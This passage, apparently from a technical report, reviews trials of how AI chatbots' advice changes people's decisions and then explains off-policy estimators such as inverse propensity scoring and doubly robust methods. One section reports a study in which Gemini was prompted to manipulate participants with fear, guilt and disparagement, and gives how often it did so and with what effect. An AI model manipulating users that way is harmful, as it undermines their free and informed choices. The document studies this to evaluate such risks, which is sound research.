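Luettgau and colleagues also found that people were more likely to follow advice after conversations that contained more of it. They point out that this is only a correlation, because they randomized the prompts and not the amount of advice. Someone determined to change jobs will probably ask for more suggestions and also act on more of them. The prompt for concrete actions increased the amount of advice only slightly, so it is a weak test of whether more advice leads to more action.

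### Money that participants believed was theirs

Researchers can avoid self-report by giving participants something to do and recording whether they do it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies that did this for Google DeepMind, with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. The studies used Gemini 3 Pro and covered public policy, finance and health.

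In the finance studies, participants divided an imaginary sum, $1,000 in the American version, between a steady fund and a risky one. About a third then turned over cards with arguments that favoured one of the funds. The others chatted with Gemini, which had a system prompt to promote one of the funds. For half of these participants, the prompt also called for manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, while for the rest it prohibited deceiving the participant or inventing facts. Everyone then divided the sum again.

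Finally, each American participant received a real $1 bonus and could keep it or stake it on the mix of funds they had chosen. The funds did not exist and nobody invested the money, but participants learned this only at the end. In the policy studies, they could donate their bonus to a campaign group, and in the health studies, they could give it up for a trial of a food supplement. The researchers had invented the groups and supplements too.

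The table shows the share of participants who changed sides after at first opposing what the cards or the AI promoted. It also shows the share of all participants who gave up or staked bonus money.

| | Cards | AI, no instruction to manipulate | AI, told to manipulate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Changed sides: public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Changed sides: finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Changed sides: health | 46% | 41% | 55% |
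| Committed money: public policy | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Committed money: finance | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Committed money: health | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Akbulut and colleagues report these effects as odds ratios, which can make them sound larger than they are. The odds of changing sides in finance were 3.44 times as high with the manipulative AI as with the cards, but the share of people who changed sides was less than twice as high.

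The cards were as one-sided as the AI, so the table shows what a conversation adds to reading biased text. The effect relative to no persuasion is unknown. The results also depend on how persuasive the cards were. The health cards looked like reviews by ordinary users and changed more minds than the cards on other topics. This may partly explain why the AI did so poorly on health, though participants also found it repetitive on that topic.

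Changes in opinion predicted action poorly. On public policy, the AI changed many more minds than the cards did, but donations rose by less than 3 points, a difference that could be due to chance. The share of participants who signed a petition, which was free to sign, rose from 34% to about 40%. This fits the mismatch between support and signatures that Hackenburg and colleagues found with real petitions.

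Finance was the only area where the AI clearly increased the amount of money people committed. Participants staked their bonus on whatever mix they had settled on, so the result also counts people who rejected the AI's fund and bet on the other one. The 8 to 10 extra points therefore show that people were more willing to bet after a conversation, but not that they put the money into the fund the AI promoted. Recording how much of each bonus went into that fund would have answered that question.

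### More manipulation without more influence

For the public policy studies, Akbulut and colleagues had another language model check every response for eight manipulative tactics. With the manipulative prompt, 30.3% of Gemini's responses contained at least one tactic, compared with 8.8% without it. Yet the two versions changed minds and raised donations about equally well. Because each participant's AI was randomly assigned its prompt, this is fairly good evidence that the additional tactics achieved little.

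The result may not hold for every topic. On health, the manipulative prompt made people more likely to change sides, 55% compared with 41%. But the researchers did not count tactics in those conversations, and the prompt may have worked in some other way. Participants in the health studies also rated the manipulative version more knowledgeable and more helpful.

The evidence on individual tactics is weaker. People changed their minds less often in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more often where it disparaged other groups or cast doubt on sources such as the media. These are correlations, and Gemini may have used guilt mainly with people who were already resisting. No tactic was associated with a change in what people did. The automated checker agreed with human raters on only 57% of borderline cases, and such errors can hide a real relationship.

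Counting tactics in transcripts is much cheaper than running a trial, and it can show that a chatbot treats its users badly. But the count does not reliably predict how many decisions the chatbot changes, which matters for any law that regulates manipulation according to its effects.

### A recommendation chosen by rotation

Researchers can also measure an AI's influence by randomizing which option it recommends, without needing a group that gets no advice. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (September 2026), Rahman, Cowan and Desai asked 240 Americans with some investing experience to rank the shares of three unnamed drug companies, discuss them with GPT-5.4, and rank them again. The researchers assigned the AI one of the six possible rankings to argue for, in rotation and regardless of the participant's own ranking.

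The distance between two rankings is the number of places each share moves from one to the other, added up across the shares. With three shares, the six possible rankings are at distances of 0, 2, 2, 4, 4 and 4 from any given ranking, so the average distance is always 16/6, or about 2.67. Participants who merely had second thoughts would therefore end up, on average, as far from the AI's ranking as they began. If they end up closer, the AI's recommendation must have moved them.

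The participants started at an average distance of 2.65 and ended up closer. The Nigerian study of health workers could not separate the effect of advice from the effect of second thoughts in this way.

The study tested two kinds of personalization. In half of the conversations, the AI tied its arguments to the participant's job, income, household and values. In an independently chosen half, it adapted its tone to the participant's personality. Neither affected the recommended ranking or the facts about the companies.

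When the AI tied its arguments to participants' circumstances, 59.2% changed their ranking, up from 35.0%, and the average movement towards the AI's ranking rose from 0.98 to 1.48. Participants rated the AI about the same on all seven measures of its quality, including trustworthiness, intelligence and the correctness of its advice. But their rating of how much it had influenced them rose from 4.46 to 5.20 on a seven-point scale. Adapting the tone had no clear effect on decisions or ratings.

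With 240 people, the study could have missed small changes in the ratings. But a company that only asks users whether they like and trust its assistant could easily overlook a change that makes it much more influential.

The effect on decisions is less certain than the rankings suggest. Participants also used a 0 to 100 slider to rate how likely they would be to invest in each share. The conversation widened the gap in ratings between the AI's favourite and least favourite shares by about 27 points, with or without the personal arguments. The choices were hypothetical and all three companies were reasonable investments, so participants lost nothing by swapping two of them.

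This may also explain why personalization had a much larger effect here than in the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, where it added only 4 points. Luettgau and colleagues asked people weeks later whether they had acted on the advice. Rahman and colleagues asked for a new ranking minutes after the conversation, and their system prompt forced the AI to mention a fact about the participant's life in every reply.

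### When the control group has its own AI

A control group that gets no advice from the AI being tested may still get advice from another AI. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, studied how people combine advice from two AIs. For a university course assignment, 69 people played a city manager who forecasts things like how many applications a grant programme will receive. They made a forecast, saw some advice and then revised their forecast.

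When the only advice came from the city's AI system, players gave it a weight of 65% in their final forecasts and their own first guess 35%. In rounds where they also saw a number from a "personal AI", the weights were 37% for the city's system, 28% for the personal AI and 35% for the first guess. If the city's system raised its forecast by 10 applications, a player's final forecast would rise by 6.5 without the personal AI and by 3.7 with it.

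The exact size of this drop is uncertain because the sample was small and the two kinds of rounds used different forecasting tasks in a fixed order. The researchers also wrote the advice in advance, so nobody consulted an assistant they knew and trusted.

In some rounds, players had to type a code within a few seconds to see the personal AI's number. They saw the number in 51% of rounds with a four-character code and 25% of rounds with a ten-character code. Across the ten rounds that required a code, 20 of the 69 players never saw the number and three always did. Small inconveniences, as well as differences between people, may therefore affect how many people in a trial hear from a second AI.

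Suppose the savings assistant gives M and S at random, but half of the users who hear S then ask another AI, get M, and respond as if they had heard only M. The share of movers in the S group rises from 35% to 42.5%, halfway to the 50% in the M group, so the estimated effect is 7.5 points instead of 15.

Both numbers are correct, but they measure different effects. A regulator who wants to know what would change if this company altered its advice needs the 7.5, because users will go on asking other AIs. The 15 is the effect of M relative to S on people who hear nothing else. Neither number measures how people would save if no AI gave financial advice. A trial of a single assistant can't measure that either, because its control group still lives in a world where other AIs give such advice.

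Researchers can stop participants from using other AIs during a short session, but not over several weeks. Akbulut and colleagues did not let participants leave the browser window. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, the control group could have asked ChatGPT about their health or careers that same evening. A follow-up survey can ask participants which other AIs they consulted and what those AIs advised.

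However, the analysis should still include people who consulted another AI. They may have sought a second opinion because the first one surprised them, so excluding them could leave two groups that are no longer alike.

### Paid participants and a single conversation

Researchers recruited all these participants, in most cases for pay. Those in the trial by Luettgau and colleagues discussed real problems, but on request. Someone who turns to a chatbot on her own initiative may be more desperate for an answer, or may already have decided and want only reassurance. The trial's results could therefore understate or overstate how much advice influences her.

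Participants also had only one conversation with the AI, often lasting ten or twenty minutes. People who use the same assistant every day may come to trust it more or learn where it goes wrong. An assistant that remembers hundreds of conversations can personalize its advice far more than one given only a questionnaire. Luettgau and colleagues therefore suggest their 4-point effect of personalization may be a lower bound.

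The chatbots in the trials also differed from the ones people use now, because OpenAI and Google have since replaced GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro with newer models. The version of GPT-4o that Luettgau and colleagues tested differed from the public one too, because they added a filter that caught potentially harmful messages and made the model write new ones. The filter was rarely triggered, since only 0.09% of messages contained potentially harmful advice.

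The randomization is a further limitation. Akbulut and colleagues and Rahman and colleagues chose what the AI would promote without regard to what suited the participant. This makes the effect of the recommendation easy to isolate, but an ordinary assistant bases its advice on what the user tells it. If people are better at resisting advice that doesn't fit their situation, these experiments understate the influence of an assistant that gives suitable advice.

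The company that runs an assistant can avoid several of these problems by randomizing a small part of the advice it gives to its actual users. These users bring their own questions, return for further conversations and talk to the current model. The company would still have to find out what they did after closing the chat, which is easy for a bank that can see its customers' transfers and hard for the company behind a general chatbot.

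## Estimate the effect of other advice from logged probabilities

A trial compares only the advice policies it tests, so evaluating another policy requires another trial. An adviser that picks its advice partly at random and records the probabilities makes many of these trials unnecessary, because an analyst can use one log to evaluate many policies that never ran.

The savings assistant gave M to 20% of its anxious users and 80% of its confident ones, and S to everyone else. If it chose at random within each group, its 1,000 entries are enough to estimate how many users would have moved under "M to everyone", "S to everyone" or any mixture of the two.

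The 20% and 80% are propensities. A propensity is the probability that the logging policy gave a particular piece of advice in a particular case. Computer scientists usually use the term "logging probabilities", and Rawat points out that the two are mathematically the same.

### Count the rare recipients more heavily

Only 100 of the 500 anxious users received M, so each of them has to stand in for five. Thirty of them moved their savings, which suggests that 150 of the 500 would have. Each of the 400 confident users who received M stands in for 1.25, so their 280 movers become 350. The estimated value of "M to everyone" is

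(30/0.2 + 280/0.8) / 1000 = 0.50

and the same calculation for "S to everyone" gives (40/0.8 + 60/0.2) / 1000 = 0.35. The difference is 15 points, which is the true effect, whereas the raw comparison gave 42.

Statisticians call this inverse propensity scoring. For a target policy π and a logging policy π₀, the estimate is

V̂(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢrᵢ, where wᵢ = π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / π₀(aᵢ | xᵢ)

Here n is the number of cases, rᵢ is 1 if user i moved and 0 if not, and wᵢ is the importance weight, which is the target policy's probability of giving the delivered advice divided by that advice's propensity. Under "M to everyone", a user who received S has a weight of zero. Under "M to a random half of each group", an anxious user who received M has a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5.

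The idea comes from survey statistics. Horvitz and Thompson proposed in 1952 that a household with a one in five chance of being in the sample should count as five households. In 2011, Lihong Li and colleagues applied the idea to logs to evaluate algorithms that recommend news articles. Dudík, Langford and Li combined the weights with predictions of how people respond. Swaminathan and Joachims later used weighted logs to search for a better policy as well as evaluate a given one.

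Inverse propensity scoring requires no theory of why people respond as they do. Wang's *Off-policy Learning in Theory and in the Wild* presents a proof that, if users differ in many ways and their responses could follow any pattern, no other method has a worst-case error that is smaller by more than a constant factor. Other methods can do better with a good model of the responses.

### What 500 weighted users are worth

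The estimate for "M to everyone" depends heavily on the 100 anxious users who received M, because each has a weight of 5. If five more of them had happened to move, the estimate would have risen by 2.5 points, compared with only 0.6 points for five more movers among the confident users.

The effective sample size expresses this loss of precision as a number of equally weighted cases:

ESS = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ²

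For "M to everyone", the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares add up to 3,125, so the 500 users who received M provide as much precision as 1,000²/3,125 = 320 equally weighted users. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error, is about 3.1 points. It would have been 1.6 points if all 1,000 users had received M.

Precision falls quickly as propensities shrink. If the assistant had given M to only 1% of the anxious users, five people with a weight of 100 each would have represented all 500. The log would have contained 405 recipients of M, but the effective sample size would have been about 20 and the standard error 12 points.

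### Normalized and clipped weights

The example so far ignores random variation in who receives which advice. Suppose 110 anxious users happened to receive M instead of 100, and 33 of them moved. Inverse propensity scoring would then estimate that 51.5% of users would move and 53.5% would stay under "M to everyone". These estimates add up to 105%.

The self-normalized estimator removes this absurdity by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of cases:

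V̂(π) = Σᵢ wᵢrᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

The weights now add up to 1,050, so the estimates become 49% and 51%. Self-normalization introduces a small bias, which disappears as the log grows, but it usually makes the estimate more precise. In the original example, it reduces the standard error from 3.1 points to 2.8.

Clipping replaces every weight above some cap c with c, which limits the influence of a few cases. This reduces the estimate's variance but biases it. The table shows how clipping affects the estimate for "M to everyone", whose true value is 50%.

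| Cap on the weights | Clipped | Clipped and self-normalized |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 or more | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 44% | 55% |
| 1.25 | 39% | 62% |

Clipping alone lowers the estimate because anxious users who moved count for less. Normalizing afterwards amounts to assuming that users whose weights were clipped respond like those whose weights were not. Anxious users move less often than confident ones, so the normalized estimate is too high. At a cap of 1.25, all the weights are equal and the estimate returns to the naive 62%.

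*Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems* (Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2018) explains why clipping is especially likely to undervalue new ideas. Clipping affects cases where the new policy gives some advice much more often than the old one did. Designers make such changes hoping to improve results, and if the changes work, clipping discards part of the benefit. At Criteo, an advertising company, the researchers looked for a cap that would let them detect a 1% improvement in one real comparison. The variance was small enough only with a cap below 100, but they could guarantee a small enough bias only with a cap above 10²³.

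That guarantee covers the worst case, so the actual bias may have been much smaller. To remedy the bias, the researchers correct for clipping separately in different kinds of cases. In the savings example, normalizing separately within the anxious and confident groups restores the 50% at any cap.

### Predict the responses, then correct the predictions

The direct method uses no weights. The analyst fits a response model μ̂(a, x), which predicts the chance that a user of kind x moves after advice a, and averages its predictions over the advice that the target policy would give:

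V̂(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₐ π(a | xᵢ) μ̂(a, xᵢ)

A model that has learned the true rates for M, 30% and 70%, gives the correct 50%. The predictions vary little from one sample to the next, and the model can make them even for advice that similar users rarely received. But the method has no check for a bad model. A model that ignores confidence learns that 62% of M's recipients move, so its estimate is 62%.

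The doubly robust estimator starts from these predictions and uses the weighted log to correct them:

V̂(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ [ Σₐ π(a | xᵢ) μ̂(a, xᵢ) + wᵢ(rᵢ − μ̂(aᵢ, xᵢ)) ]

Suppose a poor model predicts that 60% of users will move after M, whether they are anxious or confident. It predicts 60 movers among the 100 anxious recipients, but there were 30. With a weight of 5, this shortfall of 30 counts as 150 users. Among the confident recipients, it predicts 240 movers, but there were 280. With a weight of 1.25, this surplus of 40 counts as 50 users. The net correction is −100 users out of 1,000, or −10 percentage points, which lowers the estimate from 60% to the correct 50%.

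The estimator is "doubly" robust because it also works if the model is right and the propensities are wrong. If an analyst mistakenly believes that everyone had a 50% chance of receiving M but has a model with the true rates, the model's errors average out to zero in each group and the estimate is still 50%. If the model is also wrong and predicts 60% for everyone, the estimate is 62% again.

When an adviser records its own propensities, a response model mainly makes the estimate more precise, and often not by much. In the savings example, a perfect response model reduces the standard error from 3.1 points to 2.6, because even a perfect model can't predict which of the anxious users will be among the 30% who move. Gilotte and colleagues found that the model hardly helped with advertising clicks, where the response rate is around one in a thousand.

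Wang describes a compromise called SWITCH, which uses the model's predictions where the weights are large and uses the weights everywhere else. With a threshold of 3, the analyst would weight the confident users and use the model's predictions for the anxious ones. This avoids the weights of 5, but the model's errors would no longer be corrected, so a prediction of 60% for anxious users would raise the estimate to 65%.

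### The adviser's input contains everything that shaped its advice

A human financial adviser notices a client's tone of voice, her shoes and whether she hesitates before answering. Nobody can record all of this, so an analyst can't rule out that something unrecorded influenced both the advice and the client's decision. A language model has only its input: the system prompt, the conversation, anything retrieved from memory or a database, and a few settings.

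Once the input is fixed, any remaining variation in the model's choice of words comes from a random draw, which depends on a number called the sampling seed. The seed has nothing to do with the user, so given the full input, the choice between M and S is as good as random, even if no researcher planned an experiment.

The analyst needs only the propensity given the full input, not matching pairs of conversations, so it doesn't matter that no two are exactly alike. If the system stores the propensity, she may not need the input at all. The 30 anxious movers count as 150 because each has a logged propensity of 0.2, whether or not the analyst knows that they were anxious. A company could delete the conversations for privacy, keep the propensities, and still estimate the value of "M to everyone". For a target policy that treats users differently, the analyst also needs to know what it would have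 advised each of them.

Confounding returns when the analyst estimates the propensities from only part of the input. If the savings log doesn't record confidence, she sees that half of all users received M and concludes that the propensity was 50%. She then gives every recipient of M a weight of 2, and her estimate is 310 × 2 / 1000 = 62%.

Jeunen and London (2023) show in *Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding* that this mistake can make the worse policy look better. In their example, one item pleases 70% of users, while a niche item pleases everyone in one group and no one in the other. Suppose the groups are equal in size and the system shows each user the item that suits her group 90% of the time. Then 90% of the people who saw the niche item liked it, and an analyst who can't see the groups would recommend it to everyone, though only half of all users would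 like it. The researchers simulated two million cases, so the error did not come from a lack of data.

The argument from the full input also fails if something other than the model affects which advice reaches the user. Wang mentions one-off promotions and human operators who overrule the system. A chatbot may also have a filter that blocks some answers, or a button for requesting a new one. If users press the button until they get the advice they wanted and the log keeps only the last answer, the logged advice depends on what the user wanted as well as on the seed.

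Even when the full input is recorded, it can leave very little randomness in the advice. Suppose the 100 anxious users who received M were exactly those who had mentioned a pay rise, and the assistant always said M to such people. Given the full input, the propensity of M was 100% for them and zero for the other 400. No confounding remains, but the log doesn't show how those 400 would respond to M. This lack of overlap is the main difficulty with AI advisers whose inputs are fully recorded, and advice with zero propensity requires other methods.

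### What the system has to record

Propensities are easy to calculate if the system draws one of a few options with known probabilities and the model only words it. If the model chooses freely, the analyst has to get the probabilities from the model itself. In *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback*, Bhargava, Jain and colleagues (2024) take the most frequent responses to a question and divide the model's probability for each by the sum of those probabilities. This works for a short list of options, but with free text a few logged responses usually get almost all the importance weight.

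The system should store the propensities when it gives the advice, because reconstructing them later requires the exact model, prompt and settings, and the company may have retired the model by then. *Fixed-Horizon Self-Normalized Inference for Adaptive Experiments* (Saco, 2026) lists what an experimentation platform should keep. The most important item is the probability actually used in the random draw, after any safety rule or manual limit had changed it. If there are more than two options, the log should contain the probability of every option, not just the one the user received.

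Overlap also has to be arranged in advance. If every acceptable option has at least a 5% chance of being given, no weight exceeds 20, but some users receive advice that the adviser considers second best. Saco warns that an analyst who instead drops or trims cases with extreme weights afterwards is usually estimating a different quantity.

Many systems also shift their probabilities towards whatever seems to work as they run, which can invalidate the usual confidence intervals. According to *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (2019), such a system may settle on one of two equally good options by chance and give it to almost everyone, so that no run of the experiment resembles the average run. Saco proves that the standard interval for the doubly robust estimator is still valid in large samples if, among other conditions, the analyst fixes the sample size beforehand,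 the propensities stay away from zero, and the response model used for each case learns only from earlier cases.

### Signs that the weights have failed

If the propensities are correct and the overlap is complete, the importance weights should average about one over the whole log. Suppose the savings assistant recorded a 20% propensity for M among anxious users, but a safety rule had cut the actual propensity to 10%. Only 50 of them would have received M, the average weight for "M to everyone" would be 0.75 instead of one, and the estimate would be 42.5% instead of 50%. Saco recommends a similar check, collecting all the cases with a recorded propensity near 20% and seeing whether about 20% of them received the advice.

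Neither check can detect confounding. The analyst who gave every recipient of M a weight of 2 had an average weight of exactly one, but her estimate was still 12 points too high. Jeunen and London prove that the average weight is always one in large samples when an analyst estimates propensities from overall frequencies.

The average can also be far from one when the propensities are correct but very small. Lefortier, Swaminathan and colleagues published logs of more than 100 million Criteo banner adverts, each showing one to six products, in *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods* (2016). As a test, they estimated how often people would click if the banners showed products completely at random.

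| | One product | Five products |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average weight (should be 1) | 0.98 | 0.37 |
| Clicks per 10,000, inverse propensity scoring | 48 | 59 |
| Clicks per 10,000, self-normalized | 49 | 157 |

With one product, the two estimates agree. With five, there are so many possible banners that some had a propensity of about one in two trillion. Such banners should contribute a large part of the total weight, but even a log of three million entries contains very few of them. The 99% confidence interval for the average weight ran from 0.26 to 0.49, which excludes the correct value of 1.

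An analyst should therefore report the largest weights and the effective sample size, and repeat the calculation with several caps on the weights. If the estimate changes from 44% to 50% when the cap rises from 3 to 5, it depends heavily on a few people with large weights. Agreement between two estimators is reassuring only when none of the weights are extreme.

### Decisions that never reach the log

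The assistant may not learn what every user decided. Suppose it asks users a month later, and 80% of those who moved their savings reply but only 40% of those who didn't. Among recipients of M, 46% of the anxious users who reply and 82% of the confident ones will have moved their savings. An analyst who treats the replies as typical of each group would estimate the value of "M to everyone" at 64%.

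Here the chance of replying depends on the decision itself, and the analyst can't tell from the log how strongly. If it depended only on things in the log, such as confidence, she could divide by that chance as well as by the propensity.

The problem disappears if the company chooses at random which outcomes to record. To save space, Lefortier and colleagues kept every advert that somebody clicked but only a random 10% of the others, and counted each of those others as ten. For the savings assistant, staff could phone a random tenth of the users who didn't reply and count each of them as ten. This works as long as nearly everyone they phone gives an answer.

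### Choosing between policies

Companies usually want to know which of two policies is better, and a log can provide a more precise comparison than a new experiment. For example, "M to everyone" and "S to anxious users, M to confident ones" give confident users the same advice, so only anxious users matter for the difference. The estimate from the log is (30/0.2 − 40/0.8) / 1000 = 10 points, with a standard error of 2.8 points. The usual alternative is an A/B test, a randomized trial in which each of two versions of a system serves part of the live traffic. An A/B test with 500 new users for each policy would have a larger standard error of 3.1 points, because chance could give one policy more of the confident users who would have moved anyway.

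Konishi, Ushiku and Saito (2026), in *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods*, found the same effect in simulations. They compared two fairly similar algorithms 10,000 times. The worse one got the higher estimate in 27.5% of trials with simple averages from an A/B test, and in 9.1% with inverse propensity scoring on a shared log. Each estimate from the log was less accurate, but the two tended to be too high or too low together, so their order was right more often.

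Analysts can use the same method to improve the A/B test. *Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation* (Jeunen, 2026) treats the test as a logging policy that mixes the two versions, so cases where both versions would give the same advice drop out of the comparison. In the savings example, comparing only the anxious users in the two halves of the test reduces the standard error from 3.1 points to 1.7. A company that can run a live test should therefore still do so, and use the propensities to analyse it.

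When an analyst chooses among many policies, the highest estimate is often too high by chance. Suppose 20 policies would each make 41% of users move, and their estimates have independent errors with a standard error of 3 points. On average, the highest estimate will be nearly 47%. Swaminathan and Joachims add that some estimates can be far less precise than others, so the search tends to favour the policies that differ most from the old one, about which the log contains the least information. They recommend choosing the policy with the best cautious estimate, such as the lower end of a confidence interval.

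Lefortier and colleagues compared several ways of learning a policy from the Criteo logs. Two of the policies had nearly equal estimates, 58.0 and 57.4 clicks per 10,000, against 53.5 for the existing system. The first, learned with Swaminathan and Joachims's cautious method, had a margin of error of 3.4, so it was probably a real improvement. The second had a margin of 14, so it could easily have been much worse than the existing system.

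The analyst should also evaluate the winning policy on users whose data weren't used to choose it. *Learning to Allocate Incentives for Incentivized Advertising via Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a system that trains one response model to develop its policies and another to score them on a different set of users. If the same model did both, a policy could get a high score by exploiting that model's mistakes.

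### Estimates next to live results

Companies often judge a new AI system by its score on a fixed set of test questions, but this score may be a poor guide to how users will respond. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) compares such scores for a programming assistant with A/B test results. None of the relationships it plots was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, and one changed direction between two phases of testing.

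Off-policy estimators are at least designed to measure the right quantity, and several companies have checked their estimates against live tests. Gilotte and colleagues compared their estimators with 39 past A/B tests. Vojtas (2018) reports in *Off-line vs. On-line Evaluation of Recommender Systems in Small E-commerce* that these tests contained several hundred billion recommendations.

Malmir, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond IPS*, did this at Meta with six systems for choosing adverts. One was the existing system, whose log they used, and five were candidates to replace it. Each served a share of live traffic, so the researchers knew its actual click rate. They repeated the estimates on 50 random subsamples of the data.

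| | Average error in the estimated click rate | Picked the best of five candidates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inverse propensity scoring | 4.1% | 24% |
| Direct method | 11.6–14.1% | 24–40% |
| Doubly robust | 1.9–2.0% | 38–44% |
| Guessing | – | 20% |

The doubly robust estimates had an error of only about 2% of the click rate, but the candidates were so nearly tied that this was still too large to choose the best one reliably. In one version of the direct method, the estimated winner led the runner-up by only 0.15% on average, and their order reversed in 24 of the 50 subsamples. Picking the wrong candidate from such a group makes little difference, and Malmir and colleagues conclude that a company should settle such cases with an A/B test.

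The direct method had much larger errors than inverse propensity scoring, yet most versions of it picked the best candidate more often. It probably misjudged all the candidates by similar amounts, which largely preserved their order. Which estimate to use therefore depends on whether a company wants to know how many users will respond or which policy will get more responses.

Inverse propensity scoring might have done better with real propensities, but Meta has no usable ones because its adverts pass through auctions, filters and caches before anyone sees them. The researchers instead trained a classifier to predict which system had chosen each advert, and calculated the weights from its predictions. An AI adviser that records the probabilities with which it chooses its advice would not need this step.

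Accuracy also depended heavily on overlap in the simulations, where the true values were known. When the effective sample size was at least 70% of the log, the best doubly robust estimator had an average error of 0.2%. When it was below 40%, that estimator's error rose to 1.7%, and inverse propensity scoring had an average error of 7.6%.

A larger log reduces chance errors but doesn't fill gaps in the kinds of advice the log covers. Malmir and colleagues prove that the possible error of the direct method includes the share of the new policy's choices for which the log has little or no comparable data. If 10% of the new advice on a yes-or-no decision falls into that category, the estimate could be wrong by up to 10 percentage points even with unlimited data. They suggest calculating this share first and using it to decide whether to rely on the log or run a live test.

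## Handle free-text advice and long conversations

The savings assistant has only two messages, so each goes to hundreds of users. A chatbot writes every reply afresh, so two people who ask the same question rarely get the same text. The company running the chatbot could still calculate how probable each logged reply was under the old model and under a new one, and use the ratio as an importance weight. This rarely works, because the ratios tend to become more extreme as the text gets longer.

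### Why token probabilities make poor weights

A language model writes a reply one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It draws each token from a set of probabilities that depend on the text so far, so the probability of the whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The importance weight is a product as well:

w = Πₜ π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) / π₀(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

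Here x is the user's question, yₜ is token number t of the reply, π is the new model and π₀ is the old one.

Suppose the ratio for a single token is typically about 10% above or below one, as when the old model gives a word a probability of 50% and the new model gives it 55%. Over a long reply these differences partly cancel, but the net difference still tends to grow with the number of tokens. If the logarithm of the weight is normally distributed with variance v, the mean of that logarithm must be −v/2, because importance weights average one. The average squared weight is then exp(v), and the effective sample size is exp(−v) times the actual sample size.

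For 200 independent tokens whose log ratios have a standard deviation of 0.1, v is 200 × 0.1² = 2 and the share is about 14%. The share falls to about one in 3,000 at a standard deviation of 0.2, and to about one in 65 million at 0.3. Tokens in real text aren't independent, so the exact figures will differ, but even a modest difference between two models can make the log useless.

In the last case, a typical weight is about 0.0001, and roughly one reply in 90,000 carries half the total weight. A log of 1,000 replies almost certainly contains no such reply, so the estimate would usually be close to zero, as if hardly anyone would move their savings under the new model.

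The doubly robust estimator doesn't solve the problem. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) shows that the estimator's correction nearly vanishes when almost all the weights are close to zero, which leaves the analyst with the response model's uncorrected predictions.

Token probabilities also differ for reasons that hardly matter to the user. "It may be worth moving your savings" and "you might consider moving your savings" can have very different weights, although savers would probably respond to them the same way. All the remedies treat some differently worded replies as the same advice, so each has to assume that certain differences are safe to ignore.

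### Compare features instead of wording

Saito and Joachims (2022), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings*, replace the probability of a message with the probability of its features, such as whether it recommends the fund. If e stands for the features, the weight is

w(x, e) = p(e | x, π) / p(e | x, π₀)

This is called a marginalized weight because each probability in it sums the probabilities of all messages that share those features. Suppose a new assistant says M to half of the anxious users but never uses any of the old wording. Every ordinary weight is zero, since the new assistant would not have written any of the logged messages. The marginalized weight for M is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, the same as if the wording had not changed.

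Overlap now has to hold only for the features, but the features have to capture the whole effect of the advice, so that two messages with the same features get the same average response from the same kind of user. Saito and Joachims call this assumption "no direct effect" and note that it is hard to verify from logged data.

To see what happens when it fails, suppose half of the M messages included a warning about fees. Among anxious users, 10 of the 50 who saw the warning moved their savings, compared with 20 of the 50 who didn't. The warning made no difference to confident users. The new assistant says M to everyone and never mentions fees, so 40% of anxious users and 70% of confident users would move their savings, or 55% overall. An analyst whose only feature is "M or S" would still estimate 50%.

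Saito and Joachims derive a formula for this error. In the example it gives

0.5 × 0.2 × (0.5 × 0.5) × (0.40 − 0.20) × (0 − 10) = −0.05

The first two numbers are the share of users who are anxious and the share of those who received M. The next bracket reflects the even mix of messages with and without the warning. The last two brackets contain the difference in how many users moved and the difference in the ordinary weights, which are 0 with the warning and 1/0.1 = 10 without it. The error would disappear if the features identified each version, if both versions worked equally well, or if the new assistant used them in the same proportions as the old one.

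Adding the fee warning to the features removes the error, but the estimate can then use only users who received M without a warning, which cuts the effective sample size from 320 to 160. An analyst may therefore get a more accurate estimate by leaving out a feature that matters only a little. In simulations with 20 features, Saito and Joachims got their most accurate estimates when they left out four.

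Marginalized weights help most when there are many options. With 10,000 simulated records, ordinary inverse propensity scoring had 1.4 times the mean squared error of marginalized weights when there were 10 options, and 12 times when there were 5,000. On click data from an online fashion shop that recommended 240 items, marginalized weights did about as well as ordinary ones. With automatic feature selection, they were more accurate than ordinary weights in about 80% of the resampled datasets.

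An analyst has to choose which features describe a conversation about savings, whereas clothes already come with categories. A list written by hand may omit the tone. *Learning Action Embeddings for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) presents a method that learns the features from the log instead. This can capture differences that nobody thought to list, but there is no guarantee that the learned features account for the advice's whole effect.

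### Randomize the prompt and record it

A company can avoid using the probabilities of text if it chooses a prompt at random from a fixed set, records the prompt's probability, and lets the model write the reply. *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* (Kiyohara, Cao and colleagues, 2025) studies this arrangement. If each of five prompts has a 20% probability, no weight exceeds 5, however long the replies are. The company can then use the log to evaluate any rule for choosing among those prompts.

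The same model must keep writing the replies. A new model would turn the same prompt into different text, and the recorded probabilities can't correct for that difference.

The weights become large again when there are many prompts to choose from. Kiyohara and colleagues reduce them by pooling prompts that lead to similar replies. For each logged reply, they estimate how often the old policy would produce something close to it, by generating other replies and scoring their similarity to the logged one. A logged reply counts for more if the old policy would rarely produce anything close to it. The algorithm then raises the probability of prompts that tend to produce replies similar to those users responded to well.

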